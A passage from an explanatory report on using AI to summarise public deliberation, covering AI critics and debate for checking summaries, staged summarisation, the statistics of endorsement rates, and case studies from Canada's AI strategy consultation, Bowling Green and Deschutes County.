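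A thousand opinions of 100 words each come to 100,000 words. A reviewer could read them in a long day but could not keep them all in mind while judging a one-page statement. One matching opinion is enough to confirm that somebody held a view, but the reviewer has to go through all thousand to confirm that nobody did, or that the statement leaves out nothing important.

Tessler and colleagues treat this as a case of scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI on work that people cannot fully check themselves. Organisers who keep whichever system gets the best reactions may reward statements that only look faithful. They propose using AI critics and splitting the work into smaller pieces, two remedies from AI safety research.

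### AI critics

The early evidence for critics came from *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), in which Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI trained models to criticise summaries of mostly short texts. People who saw the criticisms found about 50% more flaws, and they spotted flaws that a writer had planted 50% more often. Those models are long out of date, and the people checking the summaries could read the whole source, which a reviewer of 1,000 opinions can't comfortably do.

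Later results are less encouraging about help in general, but they make it clearer which kind works. In the fact-checking study by Jain and colleagues, raters who saw the AI's verdict, explanation and confidence relied on the AI too much. Showing them only search results and quotations avoided this and raised the combined accuracy of raters and AI to 91.3%, but the benefit disappeared as the raters gained practice.

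*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) found no overall advantage from two simple ways of helping people judge answers from GPT-4, a 2023 model. Reading arguments for both possible answers did help people when the model was wrong. In a second experiment, people who researched the AI's answers online became more confident in them, including the wrong ones.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, had two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argue for opposite answers to questions about little-known technology. Human judges were right 41.3% of the time before the debate and 57.6% after it. A single AI arguing for one answer did not help. With two answers to choose from, 57.6% is not far above guessing, but the researchers had balanced the group so that about half the judges began with a mistaken belief about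 the topic.

Debate helped AI judges less reliably. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to about 79%, though that drop could be due to chance. Both scored far higher than the people, so the experiment supports the claim that debate helps human judges more strongly than it supports having humans do the judging.

Scientific publishing already uses AI critics on a large scale. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) reports that in a trial at the AAAI-26 conference, people valued AI reviews for catching technical errors that human reviewers had missed, but also complained of nitpicking, misreadings and extra work.

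These results suggest checking a deliberation summary with a critic that supplies evidence and leaves the verdict to the reviewer. For example, the critic might list nine contributions about late shifts next to the closest sentence in the summary. Ordinary software can confirm that the quotations are genuine, and a second AI can argue that the summary already covers the point. None of these experiments tested critics on deliberation summaries, and people often don't agree on whether a summary is fair, which leaves no correct answer to score against. Organisers can at least test the critic by deleting a few points from a good summary and counting how many it finds.

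### Merging in stages

The alternative is to keep each piece of work small enough for a person to check. The layered plan by Tessler and colleagues does this by seating residents at 100 tables of ten and grouping the tables into ten clusters, with one statement for each table, one for each cluster and one overall. If comparing a statement with its ten sources takes ten minutes, checking all 111 takes about 18 hours. Checking only the overall statement, the ten cluster statements and the statements from 20 random tables takes about five.

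Even if every statement is a reasonable account of its ten sources, a small difference in how the AI writes table statements can still make a view disappear or look more widely held than it is. Suppose everyone, including the 80 late-shift residents, sits at a random table, and the AI mentions a view only when at least three of its ten sources contain it. About four tables in 100 will have at least three late-shift residents. Three of those tables will almost never fall in the same cluster, so the view will almost never reach a cluster statement. If two sources are enough, about 19 table statements and about six of the ten cluster statements will mention late shifts, and the view will reach the final statement. Because most cluster statements mention it, this 8% view may then look like a majority concern.

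Reporting the number of residents who hold each view would prevent both distortions, because a view held by 80 residents would still be recorded that way at the top level. *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation* (2026) takes a similar approach to conflicting reviews. It traces the loss of minority views to the way systems combine opinions, not to missing information. It proposes merging recorded opinions by explicit rules and using the language model only to write up the result.

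Errors can also build up from stage to stage. If each stage keeps a given point 95% of the time, three stages keep it about 86% of the time (0.95³). Invented claims are harder to catch. A false sentence in a table statement becomes source material for the cluster statement, so a reviewer who compares only those two will find that they match. *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021) describes this weakness in an early system that summarised books in stages. The system's human checkers compared each summary only with its direct input, and the paper suggests that letting them consult the original book might have reduced how much errors accumulated.

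Ou and Lapata (2025), in *Context-Aware Hierarchical Merging for Long Document Summarization*, confirm that repeated merging can amplify invented content. In their tests on legal texts and stories, returning source passages to the merging process consistently improved the summaries. Reviewers can do something similar by tracing a few claims from the final statement back to individual contributions, and a few contributions forward to the final statement.

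Summarising in stages reduces some errors. Cunningham and colleagues had five models summarise 50 European Parliament debates, then asked another model to reconstruct each speaker's contribution from the summary alone. A poor reconstruction meant that the summary had left out or distorted what that speaker had said. When the models summarised a whole debate at once, most of them neglected people who spoke in the middle, and telling them to give everyone equal attention did not fix this. Earlier tests on opinion summaries had found no such order effect, so the effect probably depends on the material and the model.

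Summarising each speech first, then combining all the issues, positions, arguments and proposals separately, greatly reduced the neglect. With only one intermediate stage, the two Claude models showed no significant improvement. Even with staging, speakers of languages other than English and parties right of centre still fared worse.

### Tracing where voices are lost

Once a test shows that a view has gone missing, the organiser needs to know which part of the system lost it. One way to find out is to follow comments through each step, as Goyal and colleagues did in the Reddit audit. The steps were retrieval (finding posts), selection (choosing which comments to use) and writing the answer.

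To test retrieval, the researchers based each question on a real Reddit post, so they knew of at least one relevant post the tool should find. The tool found that post for 35.7% of questions from large communities and 42.6% from small ones, and was more likely to find it if users had upvoted it. Better matches had usually not taken the post's place. For 79% of a sample of 589 questions, nothing the tool retrieved was closer in meaning to the question than the original post.

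To study how the tool selected comments, the researchers compared the ones it used with others in the same threads. The typical comment it used had outscored 91% of the comments in its thread in users' votes, while the typical unused one had outscored 45%. Comments with a score of zero or less made up 5.1% of all comments but only 0.5% of those selected. The tool also favoured formal, directive language over personal experience.

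Writing the answers removed much of the personal voice still left in the quoted comments. Words such as "I" and "my" fell from 3.3% of the text in the comments to 0.06% in the answers. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5 also used few such words when they answered the same questions, so this seems to be a general feature of AI-written answers. Without these words, one resident's comment, such as "I could no longer get to work", can become advice that seems to come from everybody.

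The audit shows associations but cannot establish causes, because the researchers could not change a comment's votes while keeping everything else the same. A council that runs its own system can record what enters and leaves each step. Suppose late-shift residents wrote 80 of its 1,000 contributions (8%), 18 of the 300 that the search passed on (6%), and one of the 40 that the AI selected (2.5%), and the summary does not mention them. Their share fell most sharply at selection, so new instructions for the writing step would do little to fix the omission. Consult and CAT process every response, so none are lost in a search, but an official who asks a chatbot questions about a large archive of submissions relies on a search much like Reddit's.

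## What an output does and does not show

Readers can draw the wrong conclusion from the text or number an AI produces, even when the AI has left out nobody's view. An official may mistake a group's statement for the opinion of a whole town, or treat a theme count as a vote.

### Group statements

A group statement shows that the participants preferred it to the others they saw. In the Habermas Machine experiments, people ranked a few candidate statements and later chose between two finalists. A statement can win because everyone believes it or because it is the one everyone dislikes least. Organisers who want to claim agreement therefore need to ask each person separately whether they accept the winner.

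Someone who accepts a statement may not agree with every sentence in it. A resident might accept a paragraph about the high street because it includes a promise of parking for disabled drivers, and tolerate a line about cycle racks. If the council wants to install the racks, it should ask residents about that line separately.

If 40 groups in a town end up with similar statements, the town may agree, or the AI that wrote all 40 may tend to produce similar text. To find out which, a person who has not seen the AI's statements could write their own for a few of the groups, using the same opinions. If that person's statements differ from one another much more than the AI's statements for the same groups do, the AI has probably left out real differences between the groups.

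### Endorsement rates

Suppose a council invites 4,000 residents to deliberate, 200 take part, and 160 of them (80%) endorse the final statement. If the 200 were a random sample of the 4,000, the margin of error would be:

1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 200) ≈ 0.055

If the council had picked the 200 participants at random, support among everyone invited would probably lie within about 5.5 points of 80%. But the 200 chose to accept the invitation, and the 3,800 who stayed away may think differently.

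If none of the 3,800 absentees would endorse the statement, support among all those invited is 160 ÷ 4,000 = 4%. If all of them would, it is (160 + 3,800) ÷ 4,000 = 99%. The council can claim majority support among the people it invited only if at least 1,841 of the absentees, or 48%, would endorse the statement. That many may well do so, but the council cannot establish this from the 80% support among participants.

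A higher turnout would narrow the range. If 2,000 people took part and 80% endorsed the statement, support would lie between 40% and 90%. It would be cheaper to survey a random sample of the people who did not take part. With a 5% turnout, if 60 out of 100 people in that sample endorsed the statement, the estimate for everyone invited would be 0.05 × 80% + 0.95 × 60% = 61%, give or take about nine points. Those 100 people would not have heard the discussion, so their answers would show what residents think of the text now, which may differ from what they would think after deliberating.

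Even for a random sample, a margin of error of 5.5 points is too small if people deliberated in groups, because discussion tends to make members of a group answer alike. Suppose each group has five members and the correlation between two members' answers is 0.2. The variance then grows by a factor of 1 + (5 − 1) × 0.2 = 1.8, which widens the margin to about 7.4 points.

A high rate may also reflect a bland text, since people may prefer agreement to productive disagreement, as Enríquez and colleagues warn.

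### Theme counts and lists of agreements

A theme count shows how many responses mention something, under one definition of the theme, but not how many people care about it. If 12% of residents mention noise in their replies about a road closure, many of the other 88% may also want quiet but have written about buses instead. The count may also combine opposite views, since "noise will fall" and "noise will get worse" both add to it. An official who needs to know how many people support a measure has to ask them whether they support it.

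Lists of agreements mislead in a different way, because each item can have majority support even when few people accept the whole list. Suppose a list contains five proposals, each with 80% approval. If a different 20% of participants reject each proposal, nobody accepts all five. If the approvals are independent, about a third of participants accept all five (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). Organisers who have the votes can count the participants who accept every proposal and publish the number.

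A list of agreed proposals leaves out disagreements by design. Five agreed proposals may be all that remain from 200, with participants bitterly split over the rest. Readers need to know how many proposals people voted on and how much approval a proposal needed to make the list.

### Canada's AI strategy consultation

A large Canadian consultation shows how hard it can be to tell what conclusions a published summary supports. For 30 days in October 2025, Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (ISED), a federal department, asked the public to help shape a new national AI strategy. More than 11,300 participants gave over 64,600 responses to 26 questions. A task force of 28 experts also wrote 32 reports.

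ISED's *Engagements on Canada's Next AI Strategy*, published in February 2026, explains that staff used survey software and four language models to sort responses into themes. The models came from the Canadian company Cohere and from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. People reviewed the work at several stages and made sure the system had "at least a 90% success rate" in categorising responses. Staff then used the system's output to draft the report, sometimes word for word.

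ISED did not explain how it measured success, or on how many responses. Taken at face value, its 90% standard allows about 6,460 of the 64,600 responses to be in the wrong category. Like a high average F1 score, a 90% success rate could hide the loss of a rare view. The figure also covers only the sorting, so it is not evidence for the sentences written afterwards, such as the claim that respondents "strongly emphasized" the need for AI talent.

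When the report appeared, the technology news site BetaKit noted in *Ottawa releases findings from AI task force and public consultation* that readers could not tell who held that view about talent, or how many people did. The political scientist Blair Attard-Frost, in *Canada’s new AI strategy is off to a bad start*, listed further omissions. ISED did not disclose its instructions to the models, its criteria and thresholds for classifying responses, its procedures for human review, or which passages of the report an AI had written. Respondents also had no way to keep their answers from the language models.

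Some of the numbers that ISED did publish are easy to misread. ISED's *Engagements on Canada’s next AI strategy*, a web page about the results, mentions "more than 11,000 Canadians" and then lists the sectors they came from, with technology first at 35%. The full report shows that only 1,860 people answered the sector question, so the 35% is 645 people, or about 6% of all participants. The question asked about "your organization", and roughly 1,900 participants were responding for one, so the percentages probably describe organisations and leave out nearly everyone who responded as an individual.

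### Disagreement among the experts

Because ISED published the experts' reports in full, outsiders could compare them with the summary. The law professor Michael Geist also used AI to do this in *An Illusion of Consensus*. He uploaded all 32 reports to ChatGPT and Perplexity and asked for the main themes and areas of disagreement. He did not analyse the public's responses.

Geist concluded that the government had softened the experts' advice until it looked like a consensus. The experts disagreed most sharply over regulation. Nearly all of them thought people had to trust AI before they would adopt it, but some wanted rules quickly while others warned that broad rules would slow deployment and put Canadian firms at a disadvantage. Some experts also argued that grants shield firms from competition without bringing them customers, and that the government would help more by buying their products.

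The department's wording supports much of this. Its pages on the task force describe "broad consensus" on some points and "widespread support" on others, but no dispute between experts. They cover government purchasing at some length, though Geist's criticism might suggest otherwise. They do not cover the argument that grants do harm.

Geist's method has weaknesses. A chatbot asked to find disagreements will probably find some, and he does not explain how he checked its answers. But Jaxson Khan, a former policy adviser at ISED, looked through some of the reports and came to a similar view. BetaKit quotes him as saying that the experts' diagnosis is "often remarkably consistent, but the prescriptions are not".

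It is unclear whether the AI or the people editing its output removed the disagreements. ISED could settle this by publishing the system's raw output beside the final report.

### Counting words in the public's responses

ISED also published the public's responses, and BetaKit's *We ran the numbers on Canada’s AI consultation* reports an attempt to supply the missing numbers. Its journalists listed keywords for four themes, with help from text-analysis software, and searched the responses for them with a short program.

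| Theme | Share of entries with a keyword |
|---|---|
| Economic growth | 35% |
| Ethical harms | 32% |
| Environmental harms | 27% |
| Productivity | 21% |

Overall, 35.6% of entries mentioned economic benefits and 34.6% mentioned harms. These figures do not show the "divided public" of BetaKit's headline, because the same people may have mentioned both. Someone who wanted growth with safeguards, for example, would do so. BetaKit does not report the overlap, though anyone with the data could calculate it.

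Keywords are also a crude guide to what people meant. BetaKit treated "privacy" as a sign of concern about harm, so a company promoting its privacy features might count as worried. The department's questions affected the words people used too. Seven of the 26 were about commercialising AI or helping companies grow, and three were about safety and trust. None asked about damage to the environment, so the 27% is striking unless BetaKit's list included the word "environment" on its own, in which case some of those people may only have been discussing the "business enabling environment", a phrase from one of the questions.

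BetaKit also suggested that ISED had exaggerated the importance of productivity by listing AI adoption second among its themes. But the themes appear in almost the same order as in the questionnaire, so their position probably doesn't indicate importance. A sentence explaining the order would have prevented the misunderstanding.

### The government's response and Scassa's assessment

BetaKit asked the office of Evan Solomon, the minister for AI, how the department had weighted the responses. A spokesperson pointed to the published summary and data and said the government was working to involve under-represented groups, but did not explain the weighting. Carole Piovesan, a lawyer who took part in an earlier federal consultation, told BetaKit that the level of detail did not surprise her, because such reports are meant to give "a flavour" of the discussion. That is a reasonable defence of a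 short report, but it does not justify phrases such as "general consensus", which readers will take as a finding.

In *Canada's AI Strategy Consultation*, the legal scholar Teresa Scassa credited the department for disclosing its use of AI and publishing the data promptly. She noted that Geist could not have made his criticism without that openness. She also warned that describing a technical method can make results look more objective than they are, and that people also slant summaries they write without AI.

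Scassa objected mainly to the report's conclusion. Respondents had called for "meaningful regulation" and penalties for companies that broke the rules. The conclusion instead reported general consensus on measures such as certification standards, audits and AI literacy, which Scassa considered close to self-regulation unless a law backed them. She called this "a rather convenient consensus", close to where the government was already heading. The conclusion also mentions strict liability laws, but only in a list of security measures.

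The Prime Minister of Canada (2026) launched the strategy, AI for All, on 4 June. In ISED's *Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, the minister calls being open to AI's opportunities and candid about its risks "exactly the pragmatic and prudent approach Canadians told us they wanted". The same day, Geist (2026) complained in *AI for All, Details to Follow* of a "disconnect" between what the government had heard and what it had reported.

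The consultation cannot support the minister's statement. Participants chose to respond, some civil society groups had announced a boycott, and the summary did not show how many people wanted what. The strategy has better evidence about public opinion. It reports that 34% of Canadians think AI is good for society and 36% think it is harmful. The approach may still be wise, but the government has to defend it on its merits.

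### Do systems that look for agreement misdescribe politics?

The Habermas Machine is designed to find agreement, and several critics argue that this gives a false picture of politics. Judging by its report, the Canadian department did not have this aim.

In *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, Palomo Hernández (2025) argues that the machine's design gives too much weight to agreement. A session always ends with a group statement, so it cannot end with participants finding that their positions are irreconcilable. Participants also never have to answer one another's arguments. The result then looks final, although in a democracy people should always be able to reopen a decision.

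Critics add that Habermas, after whom the machine is named, did not recommend aiming for consensus. In Palomo Hernández's reading, Habermas wanted people to argue in a way that leaves them open to agreement, and accepted that they might not reach it. In *Toward an Artificial Deliberation?*, Volpe (2025) thinks AI could help deliberation but sees problems in a machine that generates consensus. In Zaghouani's summary, Volpe's point is that Habermas treated consensus as a precondition for discussion, not its goal. People who argue need enough common ground to understand each other's reasons, but that doesn't mean they should end up agreeing.

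Henrik Skaug Sætra's *Computation and Deliberation* (Communications of the ACM) makes a more practical objection, that the machine might find wording everyone can accept while the underlying conflict remains. The experiments measured agreement and endorsement, but did not test whether participants came to respect or trust each other more. Sætra also worries that people will examine a statement less critically if they believe an AI is neutral.

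Tessler and colleagues reply that common ground can be a set of shared beliefs, but it can also be a statement such as "The group agrees on X, but disagrees on Y", which gives people an agenda for their next discussion. People may also accept a result they dislike because the process was fair. In surveys after the experiments, participants often said they had learned about other viewpoints, and almost never said they had felt unwanted pressure to adopt one.

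This reply shows that an AI mediator need not hide conflict. It is a weaker defence of the system the researchers tested, which chose statements by predicted agreement, because people may rate a text that plays down a dispute more highly than one that describes it accurately. *Habermolt* notes that Pol.is already takes another approach by using votes to show how opinion divides. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) argues more generally that deliberation should leave genuine conflicts of values visible.

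The critics have not shown that the machine misled anyone. Palomo Hernández worked from the developers' publications and did not observe the system in use. Some groups also need an agreed text, such as neighbours writing rules for a shared garden. But the critics are right that a procedure that always produces a common statement will produce one however divided the group is, so the statement is not evidence of consensus. People's separate ratings of the issue are better evidence, and these did become less divided in the 2024 experiments.

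An official who wants to know where people stand should ask for a description of the disagreement. Organisers can test the description by showing each side the paragraph about its own position and asking whether it is fair. Asking people to approve the whole text would not be enough, because they may approve a caricature of their opponents.

### When AI personas stand in for people

Some outputs come from discussions in which no member of the public took part. A language model plays a set of invented citizens, or *personas*, who answer questions and debate. Such a simulation costs much less than a real Deliberative Poll, and its transcripts can look convincing.

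In *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, Jang, Min and colleagues (2026) had six models, including GPT-6-sol, answer eight policy questions as 640 personas from an existing dataset, then compared the answers with Korean survey results. On average, the answers differed from those of real people by 23 to 31 percentage points, depending on the model. Among GPT-6-sol's personas, 98% wanted looser income limits on housing loans, compared with 53% of the public. Its personas also matched the survey on which of two demographic groups favoured a policy more in only 49 of 110 comparisons.

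The personas' debates were no more reliable. Many personas changed sides, but this was weak evidence that they had persuaded one another. In five of the six models, the groups ended up in nearly the same place when the researchers let each persona see only its own earlier remarks.

The researchers also tried to reproduce a real Deliberative Poll, held in South Korea in 2017, on whether to resume building two nuclear reactors. Among panel members who took a side, support for resuming rose from 57.0% to 59.2% during the poll. The researchers built 498 personas from real respondents' records and had them read summaries of the cases for and against, then debate. With all six models, a majority of personas ended up opposing resumption, unlike the real panel.

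These personas had only five facts about each respondent, and short summaries instead of three days with experts. Richer profiles might help, but there is little evidence that they would. In the survey test, adding a detailed life story to each persona's demographic profile did not bring the answers closer to the public's.

Wali and Tayyab (2026), in *Before You Poll with LLMs*, tested how LLM personas change their minds, using data from America in One Room, a 2019 Deliberative Poll of 526 US voters. The voters became less hostile to the opposing party by 0.21 points on a scale from 0 to 10. After reading balanced briefings, GPT-5.1's personas became more hostile, by 0.50 points. Personas from three other models became less hostile, but by five to seven times as much as the voters did, and those from a fifth model hardly changed.

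That comparison is not quite fair, because the voters also met and talked, while the personas only read. The models are no longer the newest, either. A second test, which avoids the first problem, used briefings on subjects such as the history of pasta. GPT-5.1's and Gemini's personas each became 0.75 points less hostile after reading them. Information about policy cannot have caused that change.

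Officials should therefore ignore any percentage that comes from invented personas, whether it describes opinions before or after a debate. The personas' arguments may still be useful. *Justice After Identity* (2026) suggests that personas can help make sure people consider neglected arguments, but cannot replace participants, who have "political standing" as well as opinions. Unlike a persona, a resident can correct a misreading of her view or vote against the council. Jang and colleagues could not test whether their personas' arguments matched those of real people, so organisers should check whether anyone actually holds each argument.

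### AI agents that represent real people

An AI agent can also speak for someone it has interviewed. *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026) had 746 people try three ways of dividing a budget for AI safety. They discussed the budget themselves with four AI personas, sent an agent to speak for them, or gave their views to a single AI that wrote the policy. Most preferred to take part themselves. Sending an agent closed 68% of the gap in satisfaction between the single AI and direct discussion, and 82% of the gap in perceived fairness. Even the direct discussion involved only one human, so these figures are weak evidence of how agents compare with a meeting of real people.

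The output of such a process starts from real opinions, but an agent's instructions can affect how much each one counts. In 5,947 simulated discussions, agents had more influence if they wrote longer messages, were less cooperative or spoke later. The researchers measured how close the group's budget came to each persona's own:

similarity = 100 − half the sum of the differences between the two budgets

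Suppose someone wants to split the money 40, 30, 20 and 10 among four priorities, and the group chooses 25 for each. The differences are 15, 5, 5 and 15, and half their sum is 20, so the similarity is 80. A group could get this high score by splitting the money evenly without listening to anyone, so a single score of 80 from a real process would not show that an agent had achieved anything. Anthis and colleagues could draw conclusions about influence because they assigned the instructions at random and compared the results.

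The researchers chose budgets because an earlier test, in which agents wrote policies in ordinary prose, produced no lasting disagreement. The agents' personas were so easily satisfied that all 1,000 discussions ended at the first opportunity. An endorsement rate from simulated participants is therefore close to useless for prose policies. Real people may also find it easier to endorse a general statement than a budget, so organisers who suspect shallow agreement can ask participants to divide up the money.

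### Facts to print beside the findings

Readers can judge an output for themselves if the organisers print a few facts next to it. The Canadian report included some of these.

| Fact | In the Canadian report |
|---|---|
| The exact questions | All 26 |
| How people came to take part, and how many answered each question | An open call, with totals but no figures for each question |
| The number of people behind each percentage | Yes for age and sector, but not on the web page |
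| The number of people behind each claim about what respondents wanted | No |
| The main disagreements and the size of each side | A general description, without sizes |
| The AI models, their instructions and the passages they wrote | Only the names of the models |
| What reviewers checked, how they did it and how many errors they found | "At least a 90% success rate", without the method |
| Where to read the original contributions | Yes |
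| What the findings cannot support | One sentence near the end, warning that the summary gives no "granular view" |

Organisers who use personas or AI agents should also state how many real people took part, and how many of them checked what an agent said on their behalf. Any endorsement rate should appear with the number of people invited, and both belong in the first paragraph because many readers won't read further. The council in the earlier example could write: "We invited 4,000 residents. Of these, 200 took part and 160 endorsed the statement. We do not know what the other 3,800 think."

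## From output to public decision: who may act on it and who answers for it

Officials who know how far they can trust an output still have to decide what obligations they have to the people who produced it. They might only have to read it, or they might have to answer it point by point. A person also has to take responsibility for the decision, because the public can't question an AI system at a meeting or vote it out.

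### Four kinds of standing

An output can serve as background evidence, an agenda, recommendations that officials must answer, or a binding decision. The more it binds officials, the more checking it needs. The levels of checking in this table are a proposal.

| Standing | What officials owe | Least checking before use |
|---|---|---|
| Background evidence | A fair reading | A link to the original contributions and a blind check of a random sample |
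| Agenda | A discussion of every item | The same, plus a search for missing themes, with separate samples for small groups |
| Recommendation | A written answer to each point, with reasons, by a fixed date | The same, plus a participants' vote on the final text and an outside audit |
| Binding choice | To carry it out | A legal basis, a vote on the exact wording by everyone entitled to decide, and a count that anyone can repeat |

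Somebody needs to check an agenda for missing themes because officials will probably not discuss anything that isn't on it. After a binding choice, there is no later stage at which somebody could catch a mistake. An AI might translate the options or suggest wordings, but a simulated election like the Habermas Machine's should not remove an option from the ballot.

Officials should decide what status the output will have before they see it. Otherwise they can treat it as a mandate if they like it and as background information if they don't. Ireland's parliament did this for its assembly on biodiversity loss, in which 99 randomly selected people met between May 2022 and January 2023. The assembly's terms of reference sent its recommendations to a cross-party parliamentary committee, as its chair explains in *Reflections from the Chair* (Ni Shuilleabhain, 2026). The committee backed all of them,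 and the government later supported all but ten. Supporting a recommendation is easier than carrying it out, but the government had to state which ones it rejected.

DemocracyNext's *From projects to permanence* goes further and argues for writing citizens' assemblies into law, parliamentary rules or binding policy, so that the assemblies do not depend on the goodwill of whoever is in office. Many people doubt that goodwill. In a 2023 survey cited in the OECD's *Opportunities for AI tools to improve and enhance citizen participation in policymaking*, fewer than one in three respondents thought their government would adopt an opinion expressed in a public consultation.

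### Can participants decide for people who were absent?

The philosopher Cristina Lafont gives the best-known argument against letting a small deliberating group make binding decisions. In *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2020), Lafont starts from the idea that people govern themselves only if they can come to endorse the laws they live under. Participants in an assembly may change their minds after hearing evidence and arguments that the rest of the public has not heard. If the assembly's verdict became law, the majority who did not take part would have to defer to it blindly, and could not vote the participants out.

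Choosing a representative sample does not solve this. If deliberation changes the participants' opinions, they no longer think as the public does, and if it doesn't, an ordinary poll would have been enough. Lafont still sees such groups as useful for alerting other citizens to neglected arguments and challenging a settled majority.

Defenders of assemblies reply that a lottery gives everyone an equal chance to serve. In *Open Democracy* (2020), the political theorist Hélène Landemore treats this as a form of representation in its own right. The chances are less equal in practice, because organisers can seat only people who answer the invitation. The defence also does not apply to open calls, which use no lottery.

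A duty to respond is a better answer to Lafont. Elected officials still make the decision, and voters can remove them, but the officials must give participants their reasons. A resident who never attended can read those reasons and dispute them, so nobody has to defer blindly. Lafont's argument, though strong against binding outputs, is therefore weak against recommendations that officials must answer.

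AI makes the problem of deference worse because people who were absent would have to trust both the participants and the software that condensed what they said. If participants vote on the final text, absent people have to trust the software less, but they still have to trust the participants.

### Bowling Green, Kentucky

Warren County, which includes the city of Bowling Green, expects its population to grow from about 150,000 to 233,000 by 2050. To plan for this, it asked people in early 2025 what the area should become. They submitted short ideas on Pol.is and voted on one another's. Google's incubator Jigsaw supplied Sensemaker, software that uses Google's Gemini models to sort ideas into topics and summarise them.

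According to Polygraph's public report, *We Asked. You answered*, 7,890 people cast 1,034,868 votes in 33 days. The average participant voted on about 131 of roughly 3,940 ideas, or about 3%. The number of participants equals about 5% of the county's population. Anyone could join and the organisers stored no demographic data, so an auditor cannot check how closely the participants resembled the county's residents.

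Doug Gorman, the county's elected head, presented the result as advisory from the start. In the Bowling Green Daily News' *BG 2050*, he described a plan that decision-makers "can take a look at" to help them decide. More than 100 "listening partners", including the city manager and the president of the local university, agreed to review the findings. The WKU Herald reported that each could use the data differently. A library or a business group can therefore act without waiting for the county, but no single body has to explain why it ignored a popular idea.

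Eight volunteer groups, working on subjects such as housing and public health, reviewed the public's ideas and combined them with their own. Polygraph's report warned readers to verify its conclusions before using them for decisions. Neither that report nor the county's plan gives an error rate for the AI's sorting.

### What residents favoured and what the plan contains

The volunteers' work led to nine priorities in Warren County's *BG2050 Strategic Plan* (2026), which the organisers presented to the county's governing body on 30 April. Three weeks earlier, planners had published the *Community Preferences Analysis* (2026), which reorganised the votes under the headings of a land-use plan. The analysis uses a "consensus index" to separate ideas that people with different voting patterns all liked, ideas they all disliked, and ideas that divided them. Comparing the two documents gives some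 idea of how the votes affected the plan.

Some of the plan's priorities match the votes well. In Bowling Green Daily News' *What Could BG Be?*, Gorman reported over 80% positive feedback for reusing the riverfront, and the plan proposes restaurants, music and recreation there. Residents also liked business accelerators, which the plan includes. They disliked the idea of branding the area an "AI capital", and the plan does not propose it.

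The plan also does not mention flooding or traffic on Scottsville Road. Polygraph's report lists both among the subjects people raised often, and the planners' analysis treats both as pressing. The plan does include a bigger convention centre and a place on the Kentucky Bourbon Trail.

This may be a sensible division of labour, because roads and drainage belong in the county's comprehensive plan, which planners are still writing. According to the Warren County Planning Commission's *Summer 2026 Newsletter* (2026), the planners scheduled more public meetings and surveys from August and expect to finish by the end of 2027. But the strategic plan does not explain the omissions or give vote shares beside its recommendations, so residents cannot tell which recommendations came from the public and which from the volunteers. Adding those figures would take little work, since the organisers promised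 to publish the full data.

### An assembly on youth homelessness in Oregon

The citizens' assembly in Deschutes County, Oregon, had a firmer route to officials. In 2024, organisers sent 12,750 invitations and used a lottery to choose 30 people from those who replied. The members met for five days over two weekends to recommend ways to prevent and reduce youth homelessness.

The assembly recorded its small-group discussions, and two weeks later members received AI summaries of what their own group and the others had discussed. The MIT Center for Constructive Communication's *CCC and DemNext take the first step* (2024) describes this as an improvement on facilitators' imperfect notes, but does not mention anyone checking the summaries. Members also reviewed handwritten notes, which they could compare with the summaries. Members, not the AI, chose the recommendations by vote.

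The Deschutes Civic Assembly on Youth Homelessness produced 22 recommendations. DemocracyNext, which helped to run the assembly, counts 23, probably because the numbering skips from 21 to 23. For each recommendation, the assembly suggested a role for the county, and county staff then proposed their own version of that role. Deschutes County's *Deschutes Civic Assembly on Youth Homelessness Key Recommendations* shows the two versions side by side.

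| Role proposed by county staff | Number of recommendations |
|---|---|
| Not applicable | 13 |
| Advocacy | 6 |
| For the commissioners to decide | 2 |
| Leadership | 1 |

The assembly had asked the county to act on six recommendations. Staff proposed that the county lead on one and advocate on two. They left two to the commissioners and marked one, on training adults who work with homeless young people, "n/a". Schools or the state are responsible for many of the 22 recommendations, so a long list of refusals is not surprising. But staff also used "n/a" for subjects on which the county had "historically not weighed in", and a new assembly may have been asking it to start taking positions on them.

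A draft reply from Deschutes County (2025) addressed four recommendations but made no clear new commitment on any of them. It pointed to an existing youth centre, promised to keep reviewing transport plans, repeated a long-standing goal of providing inpatient psychiatric care for minors, and left the fourth undecided. The final letter was broader, and Lerten reports in *Deschutes County commissioners support recommendations by Civic Assembly on Youth Homelessness* that the commissioners voted unanimously to support eight of the 22 recommendations.

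Other bodies did more. In DemocracyNext's *A year of action in Deschutes County*, Josh Burgess, the assembly's local organiser, says that the cities drew up an action plan, the school district sent a reply nobody had requested, and some state legislators credited the assembly with partly inspiring a bill. A year later, members were pleased with the cities but "underwhelmed" by the county. Burgess has an interest in presenting the assembly as a success, so the criticism of the county is more credible than the praise. Before the assembly began, Burgess had insisted on a firm commitment from elected officials to follow through, but that commitment evidently left each body free to decide how much to do.

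### Which proposals officials adopt

Research on older forms of participation found a similar pattern. *Cherry-picking participation* (Joan Font, Graham Smith and colleagues, 2018) followed 571 proposals from local participatory processes in Spain. Proposals were less likely to survive if they were expensive, challenged existing policy or lacked support inside the municipality. These features mattered more than the design of the process, although better-designed processes had more of their proposals carried out.

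Some of this selection is reasonable, since councils have limited budgets and staff may know why an idea would fail. It becomes misleading when officials adopt what they had already planned and present it as the public's influence. In Deschutes, the county's strongest commitment was on psychiatric care, which its commissioners already wanted. The assembly may have strengthened their case, but the county's letter is not evidence that the assembly changed their minds.

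Ideas can also disappear before officials see them. For *An AI-Powered Framework for Analyzing Collective Idea Evolution in Deliberative Assemblies*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2025) recorded 19 students who spent three days discussing sustainability at MIT. The students drafted 29 recommendations and passed the 16 that won at least 80% approval. A language model found 488 suggestions in the transcripts, and the researchers examined the 100 that were furthest in meaning from any recommendation. They judged 13 of these to be distinct, practical ideas that the students had overlooked. Most of the rest overlapped with a recommendation or expressed a general priority.

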